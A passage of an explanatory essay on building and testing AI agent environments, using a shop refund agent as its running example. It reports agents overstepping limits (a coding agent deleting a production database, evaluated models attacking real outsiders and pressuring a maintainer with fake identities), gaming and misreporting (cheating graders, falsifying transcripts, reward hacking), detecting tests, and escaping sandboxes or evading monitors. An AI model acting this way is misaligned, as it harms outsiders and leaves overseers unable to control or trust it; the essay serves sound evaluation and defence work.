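| Refresh | Publish a new numbered version on a fixed schedule | The ledger keeps enforcing last year's rules |

The agent's language model usually runs on another company's machines, so the program that passes its commands to the container needs a network connection, but the container doesn't.

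The clock is easy to overlook because it causes no problems at first. For example, the fake ledger may refuse refunds on charges more than 90 days old, as the real service does. If the container uses the real date, a refund task will work for three months and then become impossible, although every file still has the same hash.

The data needs checking for the same reason as a project's history. If the engineers copied the kettle order from the shop's records after an employee dealt with the complaint, the order may contain a note such as "second charge refunded". They should remove the note or copy the order as it stood when the customer wrote.

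For the control runs, the engineers can write a short script that lists the charges, refunds one and sends the email. The script contains no language model, so it should pass every time, and any failure points to a problem in the environment. A second script that refunds both charges should always fail, and if it passes, the grader is broken.

Rerunning an unchanged agent is a less sensitive check, but it can reveal problems that the scripts miss, such as a new error message that confuses the agent. If the agent succeeds in 75% of 128 trials, the standard deviation of that score is about 3.8 points, and about 5.4 for the difference between two sets of trials. A fall to 60% would stand out, but a fall to 70% could easily be chance. The agent also has to stay unchanged, which is difficult to ensure if another company hosts its model.

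Everything the engineers pin will eventually go out of date, so they also need a schedule for updating the task. Terminal-Bench uses three-part version numbers that show how each update affects old scores. The first number goes up when a change affects what the agent encounters, so everyone has to rerun their agents. The second goes up when only the grader changes, so engineers can rescore old attempts. The third goes up for changes that leave old scores valid, such as corrected documentation.

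In the shop example, a new version of the payment package would raise the first number. A grader that wrongly rejected some polite emails would raise the second, provided the engineers had kept the emails. When a weekly contract test finds a new rule at the payment company, the engineers should update the ledger without waiting for the next scheduled version. They can then run the unchanged agent on the old and new images, as they would for a new package, to see whether the new rule has made the task harder.

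## What happens when tests reach live systems

The shop's engineers do most of their testing on a fake ledger, but their weekly contract test sends real requests to the payment company. A mistake in that test can move real money or bother real people. The risk depends largely on whether a test only reads information or also changes something.

### Calls that read and calls that change something

Listing a customer's charges is a read-only call, so the engineers could send it 128 times without changing the payment company's ledger. Requesting a refund is a state-changing call because it alters the ledger, which may change the answer to the next request.

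The dangers Graves sees in probers that change data also apply to the shop's contract test, which could break its own later checks, lose the ability to make further changes, or affect users. If it refunds the same test charge every Monday, it will pass the first week and fail the second, because nothing is left to refund. If the engineers make a new double charge each week instead, the payment company may notice repeated refunds to one card and freeze the account. The shop's stock system might also count each refund as a returned kettle and offer customers kettles that don't exist.

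Read-only calls can do harm too. They can use up a request limit that customers' orders also depend on, or copy private data somewhere it shouldn't be. It can also be hard to tell which calls only read. If the refund agent's database tool accepts any command, the agent can use it to look up an order or to delete one.

Some changes that tests make are easier to reverse than others. A database can roll back a group of changes, as it did in Heinemeier Hansson's tests, but a test can't recall an email after sending it.

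### Two accidents without an agent

On 17 June 2021, the streaming service HBO Max sent some of its subscribers an email with the subject line "Integration Test Email #1". According to Next TV's *HBO Max Sends Test Email to Some Subs, Blames Intern*, the body contained only a note that integration tests used this template. KSAT (2021) reported that many subscribers were confused and some suspected a marketing campaign for a new show.

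HBO Max mistakenly sent a test email to part of its mailing list. About an hour later, it apologized and said an intern had done it, but it didn't explain how a test came to use real subscribers' addresses. The email went out through SendGrid, a commercial email service, according to Vumetric's *HBO Max blames mistaken "Integration Test" email on an intern* (2021). The accident did little more than embarrass the company, but only because the message was harmless. A test of a template for overdue bills would have caused more trouble.

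A more serious accident happened in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. During a drill, a worker at the state's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a real alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The worker said he had mistaken the drill for a real attack. The US Federal Communications Commission found that staff sent test alerts and live alerts from the same screen, and that the confirmation prompt had the same wording for both. It also found that one person could send the alert without anyone else's approval.

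In both cases, one person's mistake was enough because the test and the live system weren't properly separated.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on social media that the agent had deleted the application's production database, although he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

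Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Lemkin wasn't running a formal test, but the agent had access to live data while developing the application, which exposed the data to the same kind of accident.

### Evaluations that reached the internet by mistake

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In the evaluations, which an outside partner had built, the models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests.

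In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company with a similar name for its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on the main public site for Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

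Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 records of past evaluations. In August, after discovering that the search had missed some records, it found a fourth, which had taken place in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. An engineer who emails customers by mistake usually learns about it within minutes, but these evaluations affected strangers who had no way of knowing that a test was the cause.

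### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on because it wanted to measure how well models could carry out cyberattacks under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and because its agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations.

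AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Several features of the set-up contributed:

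- AISI had turned off the model developers' filters against cyberattacks.
- Nothing in the instructions told the agents not to act against outsiders.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Mythos 5 also took such actions in some runs where it had the correct instructions.
- AISI wasn't monitoring the runs live. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

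The agents didn't break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's other systems, but the sandbox didn't stop them from reaching the outside world.

After the incident, a success in later trials would also have been weaker evidence of an agent's own ability. One agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used. Graves's warning about probers applies here, since the agent changed the live system and later trials no longer started from the same state.

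The Record called this the third major disclosure in three weeks of agents affecting real systems during evaluations. The earlier two covered Anthropic's first three incidents and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### Which controls would have prevented these accidents

Engineers use several controls to limit the damage a live test can do. The table shows which of these controls would have prevented each of four accidents.

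| Control | HBO Max email | Hawaii alert | Replit database | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test account from the provider | Yes, if it delivers nothing | Yes | Yes, with a development copy of the data | No |
| Separate credentials | Yes, if they can't reach the subscriber list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read-only access | Only by preventing the test | Only by preventing the drill | Yes | Mostly |
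| List of permitted addresses | No | No | No | Yes, if the list is narrow enough |
| Limit on spending or volume | Would have reduced the damage | No | No | No |
| Undo | No | No | Repaired it afterwards | In part |

Many payment companies offer **test accounts** with made-up card numbers, so that a refund request gets a realistic reply but moves no money. A test account is a fake that the service's owner maintains, which Graves considers the best kind of fake. It can still behave differently from the live service. For example, if refunds in the test account complete at once, the shop's engineers will never see in testing the refusal that a pending refund causes.

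**Separate credentials** are passwords or keys that work only for testing. An agent can't delete a production database if its password opens only a development copy, which is essentially the fix Replit announced. But credentials protect only systems that require them. Anyone can open an account on a public website, and in AISI's test the agent opened one itself.

**Read-only access** works well on a database, because the database rejects any command that would change data. It would have suited AISI's test, since the agents needed the internet mainly to download tools, and read-only access rules out submitting code and sending messages. On the web it is harder to enforce, because websites differ in how they handle requests and even a request for a page can carry information out. It also doesn't protect private data. Opus 4.7 could have copied the company's user records with read-only access,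 though it couldn't have deleted any.

A **list of permitted addresses** limits which outside systems a program can contact. Engineers have to enforce it outside the container, where the agent can't change it. Such a list would not have helped HBO Max, whose test presumably had to reach the email service. AISI would have needed something more precise than a list of websites, because programmers use the same site to download tools and to submit code. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is adding them to its simulated networks.

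Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the evaluations had been isolated as intended. The isolation still needs checking, and a short script could do this before each run by trying to reach several public websites from inside the container and stopping the run if any replied.

Limits on spending and volume reduce the size of an accident. A limit of 10 emails would have kept the HBO Max message from most of the people who received it. A limit on the number of messages would not have helped in Hawaii, where a single message reached everybody. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in Mythos 5's worst run, the model kept up its attack until it reached a limit on the amount of text it could process.

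Undoing an action helps only where somebody controls the records. Lemkin recovered his database. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agents had left on its site, but people had already read the messages, and neither organization could reverse that.

### Why instructions are not a control

Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, and it deleted the database anyway. AISI later tested how much instructions and evidence affected Mythos 5 by restarting the model from a summary of its work just before it submitted the malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). A language model simulated every tool, so nothing reached the real internet.

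The researchers edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even with all 16. When they asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. They then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

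Instructions clearly have some effect, since attacks fell from 100% to 12%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or developer, and that the model might follow it more reliably from them. But a 12% failure rate is far too high for a test on a live system. In a post about the investigation, AISI (2026) says evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

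Monitoring is a partial exception, because it depends on the agent's actions rather than its intentions. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. Other monitors, which examine a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

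### The shop's live test

Rare mistakes become likely when engineers repeat a test many times. If the refund agent does something harmful in 1% of independent trials, it has about a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 128. Even at 0.1%, the chance is about 12%. This is another reason for the shop to run its 128 trials on the fake ledger and only a few on the live service.

For those few, the engineers can combine several of the controls:

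- They give the agent a payment key that works only on a separate account, which contains only charges to the company's own card.
- They keep the balance on that account at $80, so that two refunds of $40 would empty it.
- The mail server accepts any message but delivers only to the engineers' addresses.
- The container can reach the payment company's address and nothing else.
- An engineer watches the run and can stop it.

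If the payment company's system doesn't allow a separate account, the engineers can have a small program check each refund request and pass on only those for the test order. The agent still receives the real service's reply.

### The reply from people who favour live tests

People who favour live tests can reply that the faults exist anyway, and that customers will find them if tests don't. Lemkin's case supports this, because he was an ordinary user when he discovered what the agent could do. AISI makes a similar argument about its own incident, calling the behaviour "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

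The evidence from Anthropic is stronger because the company had tested its models before release, and it says those tests gave no warning of behaviour this severe. None of the tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the environment was simulated or real. The company learned of this gap from the four accidents.

Once evaluators knew what to look for, they could reproduce the behaviour without using a real system. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes using this method to test an OpenAI model before its public release. Similarly, the shop's engineers learn about pending refunds from one live attempt, which they then copy into the ledger.

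Simulations are less useful for estimating how often a fault will occur in real use. In AISI's scenarios, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% and 0.3% of runs. In Anthropic's simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, both models took harmful actions about 30% of the time. The simulations differed in design and in what they counted as harmful, so neither gives a reliable estimate for other situations.

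Models also sometimes notice the simulation. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tools' replies were made up. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't be sure whether the lower rates come from better training.

But these arguments don't show that AISI's live test was worth its risks. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same behaviour in simulations, which somebody could have built first. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented harm. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

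Google sometimes disrupts its live systems on purpose. Once a year, its engineers simulate disasters, and in one exercise they cut the company's headquarters off from everyone else. They also run thousands of smaller tests each week that introduce faults into live systems, using tools that usually restore service before the disruption becomes serious. Graves recommends such tests only for systems that can tolerate faults and where the costs and risks are acceptable. Google owns the systems it disrupts, and its own employees bear much of the disruption, whereas the maintainer in AISI's test had not agreed to any of it.

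The shop can meet this standard by using its own card and mailbox, but it can't remove all the risk before launch. If the agent does nothing harmful in 128 trials on the fake ledger, its true rate of harmful acts could still plausibly be as high as 2.3%, or about 23 in 1,000 real complaints, even if the fake ledger behaves exactly like the real one. The engineers could have an employee approve each refund for the first few hundred complaints, and relax that rule only if the employee finds that the agent's requests are right.

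## Where agents differ from the software that tests were built for

Engineers who write mocks and hermetic builds can usually make three assumptions about an ordinary program, each of which can fail with an agent. The first is that a mistake in a fake ledger doesn't change the program that uses it, so the mistake may hide a bug but won't create one. The second is that the program can't detect that the ledger is fake. The third is that it has no reason to try to escape its container.

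### Mistakes that an agent learns

Suppose the shop's engineers train the refund agent on complaints about double charges, using a ledger with one fault: when a refund request contains an unknown charge number, the ledger refunds the customer's latest charge instead of rejecting the request. In these tasks the latest charge is always the duplicate, so an agent that makes up a charge number succeeds every time, while one that looks up the charges and chooses one succeeds half the time because some complaints are complicated.

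At first, one attempt in 128 uses a made-up number, and those attempts score twice as well as the rest. In a simple kind of training, where each behaviour becomes more or less common in proportion to its average score, the odds of a made-up number start at 1 to 127 and double every round. About half the attempts use one after seven rounds, and 89% do after ten. Real training methods are less tidy, but they also tend to make higher-scoring behaviour more common. An ordinary program that sent a wrong number once in 128 requests would still do so after ten runs of the same test.

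Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to get the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. OpenAI found an example in ChatGPT use, where its models, starting with GPT-5.1 in 2025, sometimes used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched for something. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4 did this in about 35 of every 100,000 replies.

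AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in some of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the scoring software. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI concludes that how a developer trains a model matters as well as the model's ability. When asked about these actions afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

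Newer models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10% of attempts on a benchmark of environments with loopholes, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. But the model's account of its work sounded so honest that peralice mistook some of the flagged attempts for grader errors, until a closer look showed that the numbers it reported differed from those in its code. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weakness in the grader of a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task by doing much of the work outside the part of the program that the grader measured.

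A tool can distort an agent's behaviour even if the grader is sound. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* describes four faults that its researchers found in their own sandbox of business records, which *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) offers as a warning to others:

- A query in an unfamiliar format returned nothing instead of an error, so it looked to the agent as if no records matched.
- The sandbox ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that thought it had filtered the database received all of it.
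- Every request for a portfolio returned the same plausible figures.
- A broad query returned only the 50 records that best fitted the rules, so an agent couldn't reach forbidden records even if it tried.

The last fault made the agents look obedient, and no failing test revealed it. The researchers found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. They invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45. The agents were only being evaluated, but an agent in training would have learned from every one of those replies.

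Better environments can also reduce bad habits. Anthropic found that biased reasoning, which it studied after its evaluation incidents, has decreased across its models over time. It suspects updated training environments are responsible and has some evidence for this.

### Agents that recognize a test

Trenk and Bly write that the program under test should be unable to distinguish a fake from the real thing. This is easy to achieve with ordinary software, because a program examines only what its programmers wrote it to examine. A language model handling refunds might notice that every customer in the database joined on the same day, a detail that an ordinary refund program would ignore. An agent's environment therefore has to give the right answers and also look realistic in every detail the agent happens to read.

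In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure would mean less if the model also considered this possibility with real users.

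Williams and colleagues made that comparison for the older GPT-5.2. They gave a fresh copy of the model a transcript and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Without prompting, models mention far less often that they might be in a test. In 26.8% of attempts at tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 reasoned that somebody was testing its alignment, compared with 0.018% in real use.

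Running real software inside a container doesn't prevent an agent from recognizing a test. The copy recognized every transcript from SWE-bench as a test, even though the benchmark's tasks use real open-source programs. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on the format, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to produce a file named solution.py. Even if the shop ran its own database and the payment company's own package, the wording of the complaint could still reveal the test.

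Some of the clues that an agent is in a simulation come from its tools. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated habitat's life support. Two readings during one watch had the same timestamp, which wouldn't happen in real life, and one agent recognized the simulator from its sensor names. The researchers made the clock advance with each tool call and gave the sensors realistic names. After these and other corrections, words such as "simulation" appeared in the agents' reports in only three of 672 episodes, and the agent didn't claim to be in a simulation in any of those three. An agent may still suspect a simulation without writing it down.

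The shop's engineers could make the same mistake with the clock they froze to keep the refund task hermetic. If the clock always shows an hour after the double charge, an agent that checks it twice will see that no time has passed. A clock that starts at that time and then runs normally is almost as repeatable and much less likely to make an agent suspicious.

### What more realistic environments change

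Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured the benefit of better tools. They took about 120,000 transcripts of a coding agent that the company's employees use and had a new model continue them with simulated tools. Another model then compared each continuation with the real one and guessed which was real.

With a basic simulator, the guesser chose the simulated continuation as the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past calls and replies, and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the guesser couldn't tell the difference. Most of these additions are familiar from ordinary testing. The database resembles record/replay, and the copy of the code lets the simulator run real commands.

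Mismatched environments also led to wrong forecasts. Before seeing how often GPT-5.4 misused the browser as a calculator, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, about a twentieth of the real rate. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their test set-up and the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

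A more direct experiment used Petri, a program in which one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and simulates the tools while another model acts in it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each move. A copy of the tested model criticized the drafts and chose the one most like real use. The researchers measured the result by showing the tested model an audit beside a real conversation and asking which was more realistic.

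| Tested model | Audit judged more realistic, before | After | Misbehaviour in the audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The models also said less often that they were in a test, although GPT-5.5 had rarely said so before. But the new audits contained different requests as well as looking more real, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It therefore doesn't show that three of the models behaved better in the old audits because they suspected a test. In the old audits, Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that were stated openly. In the new ones, the harm was part of routine work, and the model often went along with it. GPT-5.5's earlier misbehaviour had come largely from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it had evidence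 of wrongdoing and nobody to report it to. The realistic audits never produced that situation.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) came closer to separating them. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models were hiding bad behaviour. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was right and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong.

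In peralice's experiment, a single line saying that the environment was part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" did change a model's behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The results may be compatible, because the line also hints at what the benchmark measures. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment.

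Anthropic's own test results are consistent with peralice's. The company used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The company gave little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

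Whether a test overstates or understates the danger may depend on what the model suspects. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model may act more recklessly than it would in real use if it thinks its tools are fake. A model that thinks somebody is testing its character may behave better than it would in real use. Both beliefs can appear in one transcript. In the refund task, an agent might send a second refund because it thinks the money is imaginary, then check the customer's identity with unusual care because it expects a grader to look.

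In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But even an explicit suspicion doesn't always prevent unsafe behavior. *SayDo* describes an episode in which a model reasoned that the environment was a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse, then poured a hazardous liquid anyway.

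### Agents that look for gaps

A compiler that reads an undeclared file does so because it always looks there. It will do the same on the next build, so engineers can find the leak by running the build in two different places and comparing the results. An agent that can't finish its task may instead try one workaround after another.

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, in sandboxes meant to keep them apart. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a service that their sandboxes shared. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging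 Face.

The agents seem to have been more interested in learning how the benchmark's scorer worked than in stealing the answers. Many of those that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that a fault in the benchmark had accidentally made impossible. When a test in an ordinary test suite is impossible, it fails and a programmer investigates, but these faulty tests gave agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

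The agents also looked for ways to alter their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them to check how they had reached the answer. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they warn that these readers were often unreliable. Engineers who use a spy to record a program's calls don't have to worry that the program will edit the list. With an agent, they need to keep that record somewhere the agent can't reach, along with the shop's ledger and stored mail.

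When tens of thousands of agents are running, at least one will probably find a gap even if almost all the others miss it. Once one agent had started the message board, the others only had to notice it.

AISI saw a smaller case when it misconfigured a cybersecurity task, making it impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduces part of the July incident with other models and shows how recognizing a test can make this worse. One model decided that its task was an artificial test of ability, which led it to try creative solutions that were out of bounds. But *OpenAI-HuggingFace* doesn't consider such awareness the main explanation for what the agents did.

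Models are also getting better at leaving a sandbox unnoticed when researchers ask them to try. In the most weakly protected simulated sandbox in AISI's December study, Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

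### Closer precedents: malware and fuzzers

Security research may be a better comparison for agents here than mocks and hermetic builds, because security researchers have long dealt with programs that detect tests and programs that search for faults.

Analysts study malware, software written to do harm, by running it in a sandbox and recording what it does. Malware writers respond by making it check whether it is in a sandbox. In 2004, Joanna Rutkowska published Red Pill, a short program that used little more than one processor instruction to detect whether it was running on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Some malware checks for other signs of a sandbox, such as a mouse that never moves or a machine with no documents, and does nothing harmful if it finds one.

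WannaCry, a program that encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017, first tried to contact a meaningless web address and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted the outbreak by registering the address, thinks the program's creators meant this as a check for sandboxes, some of which answer every request to keep malware running. A test double that accepts every request is easy to recognize, and the shop's ledger has the same fault if it accepts a charge number that doesn't exist.

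Analysts responded by making their sandboxes look used, with old files and a moving mouse. They also examined a program's code without running it, forced it past its own checks, or ran it on both virtual machines and ordinary physical computers and looked for differences. In 2014, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used this last method on 110,005 samples and found 5,835, about 5%, that avoided detection by behaving differently.

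All of these methods have counterparts for agents. Realistic sensor names and better audits hide the test, and Anthropic's readings of a model's internal state resemble examining the code. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real work resembles running a sample on two kinds of machine. But malware usually checks whether it is being tested with a particular piece of code, which analysts can disable in every copy once they find it. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can come from anything it reads and can vary between attempts, so there is no single check to remove.

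Comparing behavior across settings is also harder with agents. An analyst can run malware on a physical computer, then disconnect and wipe the machine. The equivalent for a refund agent is dealing with real customers, which the developer can observe only after releasing the agent. Noticing the test is often a sign of bad intent in malware, but not in agents. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow it to say that it suspects a test, provided it behaves as if the consequences may be real.

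Fuzzers are a better guide to the gaps. A fuzzer is a program that sends another program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. In 1988, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin had students feed random characters to the standard Unix programs, and about a quarter to a third of the programs crashed or froze. Many modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it, which is a little like training an agent by reward. Engineers now run fuzzers on their own software before release and save each input that causes a crash as a permanent test.

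Builders of agent environments can do the same to their tools and graders. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* recommends attacking the tools before collecting any data, and its researchers wrote a script of 15 checks to confirm their repairs. The shop's engineers could send their ledger thousands of refund requests with random charge numbers and amounts. The ledger would accept the first made-up number, exposing the fault that the agent learned to exploit.

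A fuzzer usually looks for crashes, which need no interpretation, but a grader that accepts a bad solution looks as if it is working. The engineers would therefore also need an agent told to get a passing score by any means inside the container, and a person to read what it did. They would have to repeat this with each new model, because a stronger one may find exploits the last one missed, as Opus 4.8 did in Jain's experiment on SWE-bench Pro.

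Anthropic has also added a deliberately faulty cybersecurity exercise, with no permitted solution, to its pre-release tests. The shop could copy this with a complaint that the agent can't resolve, such as a request for a refund that the payment service always rejects. The agent should email the customer to say that an employee will deal with it. Any refund in the ledger, on any charge, would mean that the agent had found a way round the rejection.
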